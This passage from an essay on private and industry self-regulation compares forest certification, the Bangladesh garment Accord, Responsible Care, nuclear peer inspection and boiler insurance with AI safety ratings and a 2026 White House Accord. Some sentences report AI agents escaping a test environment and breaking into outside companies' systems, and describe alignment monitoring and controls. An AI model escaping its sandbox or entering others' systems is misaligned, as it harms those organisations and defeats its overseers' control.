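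Evidence from Mexico was less encouraging. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, tested FSC certification there and could not reject the hypothesis that it had no effect on forest loss. Their 2015 working paper describes an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 3,010 forest units, most of them private or community-owned. Of these units, 64 held FSC certification at some point. The researchers used satellite images to measure yearly clearing in each unit from 2001 to 2012. They matched certified units with similar uncertified ones and also compared each unit with itself before and after certification. The main estimates pointed to slightly more clearing under certification, but none was statistically significant.

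The difference is partly due to who joined. Environmental groups chose their Chilean targets because those companies were clearing a lot of forest. Properties in the three schemes had been losing natural forest at 1.83% a year, more than twice the rate for central Chile. In Mexico, promoters of certification began with forests that were already well managed. A forest that already complies can earn a certificate without changing anything. Blackman and colleagues cite an earlier review of more than 1,000 corrections that certifiers demanded from 35 Mexican forest units. Most of these corrections concerned minor procedures, and they dealt more with social, economic and legal matters than with the environment.

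Certification also had less clearing to prevent in Mexico, where owners in the sample cleared about 0.1% of their land each year, while the Chilean companies converted over 2% of their natural forest. With so little clearing and only 64 certified units, the Mexican estimates are imprecise. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that they are compatible with a reduction of about a quarter, as large as the top of the Chilean range. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline findings suggest. The Mexican study also could not detect forest degradation, such as the removal of the most valuable trees, which certification might reduce without affecting the area cleared.

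Elsewhere the record is mixed. Blackman and colleagues found six earlier studies that tried to correct for the tendency of good managers to seek certification. One, in Indonesia, found that FSC certification reduced deforestation. Studies in Peru and Cameroon found no effect. Certification seems most likely to work where a campaign brings in the firms doing the damage and the standard forbids that damage in terms an outsider can check.

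### From factory audits to a binding contract

Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Cracks had appeared in the walls the day before, and managers had ordered the workers back inside. Clothing brands had been sending auditors to their suppliers for years. According to a campaigners' account, Intengine's *Bangladesh Accord Member*, many of the brands had audited factories there in the months before the collapse without finding or correcting the violations.

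A typical social audit covered wages, working hours, child labour and visible hazards such as locked exits. The auditor was rarely a structural engineer. The brand could keep the report private, and nobody could make the brand help pay for expensive repairs to the factory.

Unions and labour groups used the public anger after the collapse to demand something stronger. They targeted H&M first and then its competitors, as WSR Network's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020) recounts. In May 2013, 43 companies from 13 countries signed the Accord, a five-year contract legally binding on the brands, with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi ones. Its main terms, listed in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, included independent inspections, publication of every inspection report and repair plan, elected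 safety committees in the factories, and a duty on brands to ensure that money was available for repairs. Brands also agreed to keep buying from the factories during repairs, which gave owners a reason to let the inspectors in.

The first round of inspections covered 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 safety problems, or over 70 per factory, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord reports on factories inspections*. The published reports included repair deadlines and photographs of hazards. Brown (2014) reported in *Bangladesh blowback* that a dozen factories had to evacuate temporarily because their structures were an immediate danger.

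Unions could take a brand to arbitration if it failed to meet its obligations, and they did so twice. They settled a case against one global brand at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague in December 2017. A month later a second brand agreed to pay $2.3 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories (The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety*). That was only about $15,000 a factory, but no social audit had ever given workers' representatives a way to obtain it. Both cases were settled, so the tribunal never decided how much a brand must pay.

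IndustriALL, one of the two global union federations that signed the Accord, reports over 48,000 inspections, 2.5 million workers trained in safety and a repair rate of 81%. These figures come from a party to the agreement, and without a comparison group they cannot show how many accidents it prevented. The repair rate may also not be comparable with earlier ones, because International Accord's *Bangladesh Factories* reports a new method of calculation from January 2026. Still, an inspector can see whether a factory has installed a fire door, so these figures are more informative than a count of certificates.

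The Accord covered only factories that supplied its member brands. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a separate Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, without union partners. Both arrangements improved conditions in many factories, but NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* concluded that they were "not panaceas". Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* noted that workers in the monitored factories were safer but still earned low wages and were afraid to report problems.

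The contract has also needed repeated renewal. Brands and unions negotiated a new Bangladesh agreement in November 2023, and the International Accord's *Annual Fee* schedule for 2027 depends on another renewal. A local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, now carries out the inspections. The model has spread to Pakistan, where the parties agreed in February 2026 to sign again (International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*).

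### Ratings and watchdogs for AI companies

AI has no label like the FSC's and no contract like the Accord, and campaign groups have so far relied mainly on publicity. The most prominent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, safety frameworks, whistleblowing and plans for controlling very advanced AI. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

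The institute's staff collected public documents and sent the companies a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts could weigh the indicators within each area as they saw fit, so the grades are informed opinions rather than measurements.

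The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report for its AI Safety Index and has to assume official statements are true. It could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose their security measures. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The Index is closer to a ranking of companies by their own published claims, supplemented by some test results, than to an audit.

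SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. It looks at how a company identifies risks, turns them into measurable thresholds, treats them and assigns responsibility for them. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for the part of its Index that covers these frameworks. A good rating means the company has written a good policy, which it may or may not follow.

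Watchdogs try to check whether companies keep their commitments. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, compared what leading developers were doing to prevent catastrophes, but its last major update was in September 2025. The Midas Project, an American campaign group, pointed out in May 2025 that xAI had missed its own deadline for publishing a final safety framework. xAI published it that August, though there is no evidence that the criticism was the reason. The July 2026 Index recorded a more serious retreat, in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

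No company appears to have said publicly that it changed a safety practice because of a rating. The Index's summary says several companies made progress, including Meta, which published a more detailed safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth. It does not attribute that progress to earlier grades, and new laws in Europe and the United States gave companies a separate reason to write fuller frameworks. The ratings do seem to have led companies to disclose some information. Five answered the institute's questionnaire, and it published their replies on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing.

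As in the Mexican forests, firms with better records are more likely to take part. The five firms that replied took the top five places, partly because the experts have less to credit when a company doesn't reply. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the first edition, and its grade fell from D to F. The low grade may have embarrassed xAI, but no large customer is known to have left because of it.

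### The employees' letter

Employees know more than outside campaigners about what happens inside an AI company, and they are expensive to replace. On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list saved that day has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that by the next day the total had passed 1,200 and the signatories included senior executives.

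The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask their employers to stop anything. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their reasoning as a coordination problem in which no company or country can slow down alone. The number of signatures therefore measures how many employees want a coordinated slowdown to be possible, not how safely any company operates.

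OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, in a response reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Earlier in July, the Future of Life Institute had reported that OpenAI already endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, but only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and on verifiable terms. OpenAI did pause some training that summer, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, said a security incident had forced the pause. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI had revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The letter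 may have made it easier to discuss slowing down, but there is no evidence that it changed how any company trains or releases models.

### Who could play the retailer's part

Home Depot could press Chilean companies because it bought a great deal of timber, had a famous name and could find other suppliers. Each possible equivalent in AI lacks at least one of these advantages.

Cloud providers are the closest in form to retailers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to other companies' models alongside their own services, and they could list only models whose developers met a given standard. However, Google and Microsoft also develop models, and all three companies have large financial interests in leading developers. A cloud provider that excluded a popular model could damage its own investment. It would also send customers to a competitor or to the developer, which can sell directly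 over the internet.

Large business customers, such as banks and hospital groups, have fewer conflicts of interest. They already demand evidence of information security from software suppliers, so they could add conditions on AI safety to the same contracts. But they mainly want protection from their own losses, such as leaked data, faulty answers and interrupted service. A bank gains little from paying extra to reduce the chance that a stranger uses the same model to design a biological weapon. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that it is unsettled whether developers or buyers of AI systems should be responsible for problems. If the law held buyers partly responsible, they would have a stronger reason to include safety conditions in their contracts.

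Home Depot did not bear the harm from lost forests, so campaigners made it care by linking that harm to its name. They could do this because photographs of cleared hillsides were easy to obtain and the timber could be traced to a company. A similar campaign over AI would have to explain a risk that has mostly not yet materialised. Shoppers also cannot always tell which model runs inside a product, so campaigners would need something like the FSC's chain of custody before they could ask people to avoid products that use a particular model.

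Public authorities are the most promising buyers in principle, because they act for the people who would suffer from a disaster. Public procurement has strengthened a private standard before. In 2004, advisers to the British government accepted FSC certificates as evidence of sustainable timber, but not PEFC's. PEFC revised its rules and won acceptance the following year. A government could buy only from AI developers that admit independent evaluators and report serious incidents.

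In the largest public dispute over AI procurement, the buyer had its own use for the technology and used its power to press for fewer limits. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports, and Anthropic lost the contract. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist similar pressure, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Procurement helps safety only if the purchasing department wants it to, and a defence ministry may value a capability more than a restriction.

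### Could anyone sign an Accord for AI?

The Accord worked through an unusual combination of brands, which had money and control over orders, and unions, which represented the people in danger and had an enforceable contract. Neither the employees nor the customers of AI firms are in exactly the same position as the unions.

Employees could sign a contract with their employer, and they have bargaining power because their skills are scarce. Few of them belong to a union, though some staff at Google DeepMind in London sought union recognition in 2025, partly over military work. A collective agreement could protect people who report dangers, or let staff refuse to work on a model that has not completed the promised tests. US law requires employers to bargain over pay and working conditions but probably not over whether to release a product, so a developer would have to agree to such terms voluntarily.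 Employees who own shares in the company may also be less willing to delay a launch than garment workers are to leave a cracked building. The anonymous signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" could hardly bring a public claim.

An agreement among customers would be closer to the original. Large buyers could promise an outside organisation, such as a consumer group or a union, that they would buy only from developers that accepted independent inspection, published the results and corrected faults by a deadline. The organisation could take a buyer to arbitration for breaking the promise. The buyers would need legal advice first, because competition law may restrict agreements among companies to boycott a supplier. Many buyers would also have to sign. The 43 brands signed together, which reduced the risk that a careful brand would lose business to a careless one. AI developers cite the same risk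 as a reason they cannot slow down alone.

The Accord's engineers could compare a building with an established code and list the repairs it needed. No comparable code exists for most dangerous capabilities of AI models. A first agreement would therefore have to start with duties that people can already state clearly, such as giving named evaluators access to a model before its release, reporting serious incidents within a fixed time, and releasing former employees from agreements that forbid them to criticise the company. An arbitrator could decide whether a developer had done these things without deciding whether its model was safe.

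Any such agreement would probably compete with one written by the developers. The timber industry created its own labels after the FSC appeared, and North American clothing companies set up their Alliance within months of the Accord. In AI, however, the leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, before campaign groups had a standard to offer.

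## How an industry regulates its own members

The Frontier Model Forum publishes advice, and its members decide how much of it to follow. Some industry associations have gone further and set rules that every member must obey. Firms have often turned to this kind of self-regulation after a disaster at one company damaged the reputation of the rest, as the American nuclear power industry did in 1979 and the American chemical industry did in 1988. Nuclear operators set up a demanding inspection body. The chemical programme brought no detectable reduction in pollution for more than a decade and may have made it worse.

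### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded the next year with a programme called Responsible Care. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required all its members to take part. The programme's codes included process safety, pollution prevention and emergency planning with nearby communities. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. No outsider checked these reports, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for ignoring the codes.

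Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000). They assembled records covering 1987 to 1996 for about 3,600 American plants owned by some 1,500 firms. Their pollution data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report their annual releases of listed chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size and industry.

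The firms that joined Responsible Care were already dirtier than their peers. Their plants then improved more slowly than those of firms outside the programme, even though dirty plants usually have more cheap improvements left to make. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. A company with a poor reputation could join, benefit from the programme's good name and change very little.

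As with forest certification, firms chose whether to join, which could distort the comparison. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) accounted for this by using the regulatory pressure on a firm's other plants, which could push the firm to join without directly affecting the plant under study. Using data from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In a companion study, however, they found that membership made accidents much less likely. The two findings are compatible because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

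From 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required its members to be certified by outside auditors. There is less research on the certified programme, and it has not established that certification made a large difference. This research includes a 2018 study of accidents by Hui Li, Neha Khanna and Martina Vidovic. A large effect would have been surprising, because the auditors certify a company's management system, as auditors do under ISO/IEC 42001, and not its emissions.

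The threat of expulsion may matter more. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four American trade-association programmes, including Responsible Care and the timber industry's Sustainable Forestry Initiative. The timber association did expel companies that failed to comply, and its programme attracted relatively clean firms.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident said the industry should set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it.

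About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, question managers and compare what they see with INPO's standards. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best grade, to 5. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of INPO, Joseph Rees describes how the institute's president showed these ratings to the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, with each company named. Executives whose plants had done badly had to sit among peers whose own companies would suffer if those plants failed. The ratings also affect what a utility pays for insurance.

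INPO keeps the ratings and reports from the public, including people who live beside the reactors, on the theory that plant staff will speak more frankly to inspectors if their comments aren't published. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to withhold INPO reports requested by a public-interest group.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depends on the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. INPO probably hastened their departure, but the company had ignored its criticism until the NRC's shutdown stopped the plant from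 earning income.

The industry's safety record improved. American reactors averaged several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Nobody can say how much of this INPO achieved, because every operator joined, so there is no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules in those years, and better operators bought plants from weaker ones. Peer inspection also failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped it.

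### Four conditions for self-regulation

Four differences between the two programmes help to explain their results.

After Three Mile Island, the nuclear utilities believed that another meltdown anywhere could close all their plants, so each had a reason to worry about the worst operator. Chemical companies had a weaker form of the same problem. Michael Barnett and King (2008) found that an accident at one chemical firm lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank after Responsible Care began. The programme seems to have protected its members' reputations even though it did not reduce their pollution. That protection would also have weakened the members' motive to discipline one another.

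Nuclear operators could see one another's failings because their own staff served on the inspection teams and their chief executives saw every rating. Chemical companies mostly relied on one another's self-reports. Anyone could look up a plant's emissions in the federal register, but their association still did not act on this information, so information is of little use unless someone has both a reason and the power to act on it.

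INPO could also sanction its members by embarrassing a chief executive in front of his peers, writing to his directors or raising the cost of his company's insurance. The chemical association's only sanction was expulsion, which it did not use. Expelling a large member is awkward for an association that depends on its members' fees.

Finally, the government could act if the industry did not. The NRC can close a reactor before an accident, and utilities knew that a poor INPO record was often followed by trouble with the regulator. Responsible Care had no comparable tie to a government agency.

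Two cases cannot prove that all four conditions are necessary, and the oil industry's experience suggests a further difficulty. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that offshore drillers create a safety institute on INPO's model. The commission noted that oil companies compete with each other, whereas most nuclear utilities had then served separate territories and had little to lose by sharing what they knew. It also wanted the institute kept separate from the industry's lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, but the industry put its new Center for Offshore Safety inside that group.

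### What antitrust law allows

Competitors that agree on rules and punish those who break them risk antitrust scrutiny. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts generally accept safety standards that an association writes through a fair process, but they look harder at agreements that exclude a rival, raise prices or limit output.

Makers of steel electrical conduit once packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a standard that would have approved plastic conduit. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that they were not immune from antitrust liability. Expulsion also carries a legal risk. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), an association may usually expel a member for breaking reasonable rules, but a court will be much stricter if the association controls something that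 firms need to compete.

A safety motive does not excuse an agreement that suppresses competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers that agreed to delay their next models would have to explain why their case was different. A shared test for dangerous capabilities would be much easier to defend, since each company could still decide when to release its product.

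Encouragement from officials does not protect companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. Congress can grant an exemption, as it did in the Defense Production Act, which has given companies an antitrust defence for certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. Without a similar exemption, AI companies can safely exchange information on accidents and testing methods, but they would need careful legal advice before punishing a competitor or agreeing to slow down together.

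### The early AI commitments

Seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and others joined later. They promised to let insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of weaknesses, to protect the models from theft and to publish reports on what the models could do. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 of the companies on the public evidence that they had kept these promises. The average score was just over half the available points. Most companies scored zero on protection against theft, though a company may have good security that it does not describe in public.

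At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks that defined intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Many published frameworks, but each company set its own limits, and no association had the power to inspect or punish a company that crossed them.

Anthropic had made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in September 2023. It pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published plans for improving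 safety and regular risk reports.

A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful developer loses influence if it stops while its rivals carry on, and the public may be no safer. A pledge that the company would probably break under pressure also gives false comfort. But the old pledge gave employees and outsiders a clear test of the company's conduct, whereas under the new one Anthropic itself will largely judge whether its lead is significant. The revision also shows that a company's own policy offers little protection when the company can amend it without anyone else's agreement. The Future of Life Institute recorded in July that other developers have weakened similar pledges. Firms in this position need an arrangement that binds their competitors too.

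### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the short text. Under the Accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend, and that stop it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways
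- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them

The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, during both training and deployment. The clause on hacking was clearly a response to earlier incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had by then reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four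 layers into law over time.

The Accord contained no deadlines, but officials announced some after meeting the companies on 3 December, as CNA reported that day. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. In a weaker commitment, the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that same January date to review compliance with the Accord. The White House statement, quoted at greater length in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), adds that by the end of December the companies will announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor alignment.

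The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, even though an auditor needs criteria to audit against. This may reflect how long it takes to arrange a complicated audit, but it also lets a company settle the auditor's fee and terms before anyone knows what the auditor will check. The phrase "minimum internal standards" leaves open whether all six companies will follow one text or each will write its own.

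Under the Accord, the company chooses its auditor. The Accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, Kumari notes in *US AI accord*. The board committee sees the findings, but the company has no duty to publish them or send them to a regulator, according to National Law Review's legal analysis, *Trump’s AI Accord*. The same analysis notes that the Accord does not specify what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

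The Accord also provides no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that a company that broke its promises could still face legal trouble. Regulators or private plaintiffs might accuse it of deceiving the public, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company had materially misled its investors. Customers might write the four layers into their contracts, and courts might come to treat the layers as evidence of reasonable care, even for companies that did not sign. All of this depends on someone outside the company learning of the breach, which the secrecy of the audit makes less likely.

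### The case for the Accord

The Accord's defenders can point first to its speed. If the companies keep to the schedule, they will have auditors about three months after signing and minimum standards after about four. ISO usually needs three years to produce a standard, and Congress has not agreed on a law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered an earlier congressional task force's proposals already obsolete. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the agreement to reporters as a start.

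They also appeal to expertise. Trump argued that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. This is overstated, since the Accord relies on outsiders to assess the controls. The National Law Review makes a better version of the argument, close to Mueller and Yoo's case for private standards. It adds that a general duty to have effective controls and independent tests should outlast a detailed technical rule.

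The agreement has also made outside assessment respectable within the administration. Officials had distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, formerly Trump's lead adviser on AI, had dismissed these evaluators' assessments as "pseudoscience", according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). Because Trump has signed a document in favour of external auditors, he will find it harder to object if a later law requires them.

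### How the Accord meets the four conditions

AI companies bear some of the harm from one another's accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, the public became anxious about the whole industry. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. But AI developers also compete for the same customers, while nuclear utilities mostly did not. If a modest accident sends OpenAI's customers to Anthropic, Anthropic has less reason to help prevent it. The companies' interests fully align only in preventing an accident bad enough to shut down the industry, and after such an accident it would be too late to start inspecting one another.

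The Accord does little to make breaches visible to peers. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump said the companies would be "policing each other", but the Accord's text gives them no means of doing so. OpenAI's auditor will report to OpenAI's board, and nobody from Google or Anthropic will inspect OpenAI or learn what the auditor found. The companies could exchange findings at their regular meetings, much as chief executives did at INPO's, but they have so far agreed only to discuss standards and best practices there. They may also hesitate to show competitors the inner workings of an unreleased model. A neutral body that collected the findings and shared only the lessons would ease that worry and reduce the antitrust risk.

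The companies cannot fine or expel a signatory, and no insurer has tied its premiums to compliance. In this respect the Accord is weaker than early Responsible Care, which had detailed common codes and an association that could in theory have expelled chemical companies. The Accord's external auditor is an advantage over the chemical programme's first years, though its value depends on who does the work. Avani Desai, who runs the certifier Schellman, warns that two developers could both fulfil the commitment with assessments of very different rigour. In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, Desai (2026) calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the assessors' work. The gap she describes is real, although her firm sells such assessments, has already certified Anthropic's management system and would gain from rules that favour accredited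 firms.

The threat of government action is also faint at the federal level. Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. An executive order in June invited developers to give the government early access to new models, but participation is voluntary (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026). In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its work will include outreach to consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. Outreach puts far less pressure on companies than the NRC's power to close a plant. State governments are a more believable threat, and California passed a law on audit standards in the same month as the Accord.

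According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, Sacks replies that existing security laws would punish companies that neglected problems. Safety advocates answer that those laws apply only after the damage. That is a serious weakness where the damage could be very large, and it is why the nuclear regulator acts before an accident happens. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who goes further than most critics and argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

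The Accord is therefore closer to early Responsible Care than to INPO on the four conditions. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, has suggested a small change that would move it somewhat closer to the nuclear model. He welcomes the independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. The agency would then learn of a failing safeguard while there was still time to act. However, it would need legal powers that no federal agency clearly has today to order a developer to stop.

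## How insurers write and enforce safety standards

A poor INPO rating can raise a nuclear plant's insurance bill, which gives its owner a reason to fix the problem before a regulator steps in. Insurers in some industries have also written safety standards, sent their own inspectors to check compliance, and refused to cover firms that fell short. They do this because fewer accidents mean fewer claims to pay.

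*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the methods insurers use. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance but draws most of the examples from other industries. An insurer can make cover conditional on following a standard, charge careful firms less, inspect the premises, leave the customer to pay part of each loss, or reject a claim from a customer who broke the terms. Some also pay for research. American car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the federal government did.

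Insurance can also make a firm less careful, since the insurer will pay for some of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's conditions and inspections reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it.

### Steam boilers

Almost 500 boilers exploded in Britain in the 1860s, killing more than 700 people. France had tried to prevent such accidents by law. In *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, Fressoz describes an official French equation from 1828 that set a boiler's minimum thickness based on its diameter and pressure. State mining engineers inspected the boilers every year. British factory owners resisted such rules, and Parliament largely left the safety of industrial boilers to them.

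In 1854 the engineer William Fairbairn and other industrialists founded an association in Manchester that inspected its members' boilers. Fairbairn refused to offer insurance because he thought owners who expected compensation would take less care. Few owners joined, and the association had fewer than 2,000 boilers under inspection throughout the 1860s. Its chief engineer left in 1859 to start an insurance company, which covered more than 10,000 boilers by 1865. By the 1880s insurers covered about half of Britain's 100,000 boilers. They based premiums mainly on a boiler's age and concentrated on maintenance, because they blamed most explosions on wear. Fairbairn's worry about moral hazard was reasonable, but far more owners accepted inspection when it came with insurance.

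The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought boiler inspection and insurance to the United States in 1866. Boiler insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (c. 1916). In 1915, inspectors recorded 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous.

Hartford also wrote standards for building boilers. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates them to 1888 and notes that the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them a year later. Laws followed a boiler explosion that destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 and killed 58 people. Massachusetts, Ohio and Michigan each wrote their own code, so a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in the next.

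The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee in 1911 to write a common code. Its members included an insurance engineer, two professors and two boiler manufacturers. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* recounts that some manufacturers and railway managers objected, but the society published the code in 1915. State inspectors then formed a national board to enforce it uniformly. By the early 2000s, 49 of the 50 states had adopted parts of the code by law, according to ASME. Many states also let insurers' inspectors carry out the legally required checks if the inspectors hold a commission from the national board.

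Hartford's records for 1880, published in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, list 170 explosions in the United States that killed 259 people and injured 555. In the ten years from 1992 to 2001, the national board counted 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure equipment.

This fall was not all due to insurers. Steel replaced wrought iron, welding improved, and electric motors replaced many small steam engines. The law also had an effect. Fitch noted that locomotive boilers, mostly uninsured, exploded less often after federal rules on their design and inspection. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, the economists Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi found that an 1852 law sharply reduced explosions on steamboats, though an 1838 law had not. But steamboat boilers had already been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile before the 1852 law.

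Hartford's own effect is harder to measure. Premiums fell from between 1% and 1.5% of the sum insured to less than 1% on average, as one would expect if inspection reduced losses. But thirteen companies were selling boiler insurance by then, so competition could also have lowered them.

### Electrical goods

Fire insurers took a similar approach to electricity. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected the wiring at the Chicago world's fair of 1893. The next year he used insurers' money to open a testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Its engineers tested samples of wire, switches and other equipment and listed the products that passed. They later visited factories to check that new production matched the tested samples. UL's mark therefore applied to the product itself, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

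Insurers and city inspectors consulted UL's lists, so manufacturers had a strong reason to seek a listing even where no law required one. Manufacturers' fees eventually replaced the insurers' subsidies. Federal workplace rules now require many kinds of electrical equipment to be approved by a recognised laboratory such as UL.

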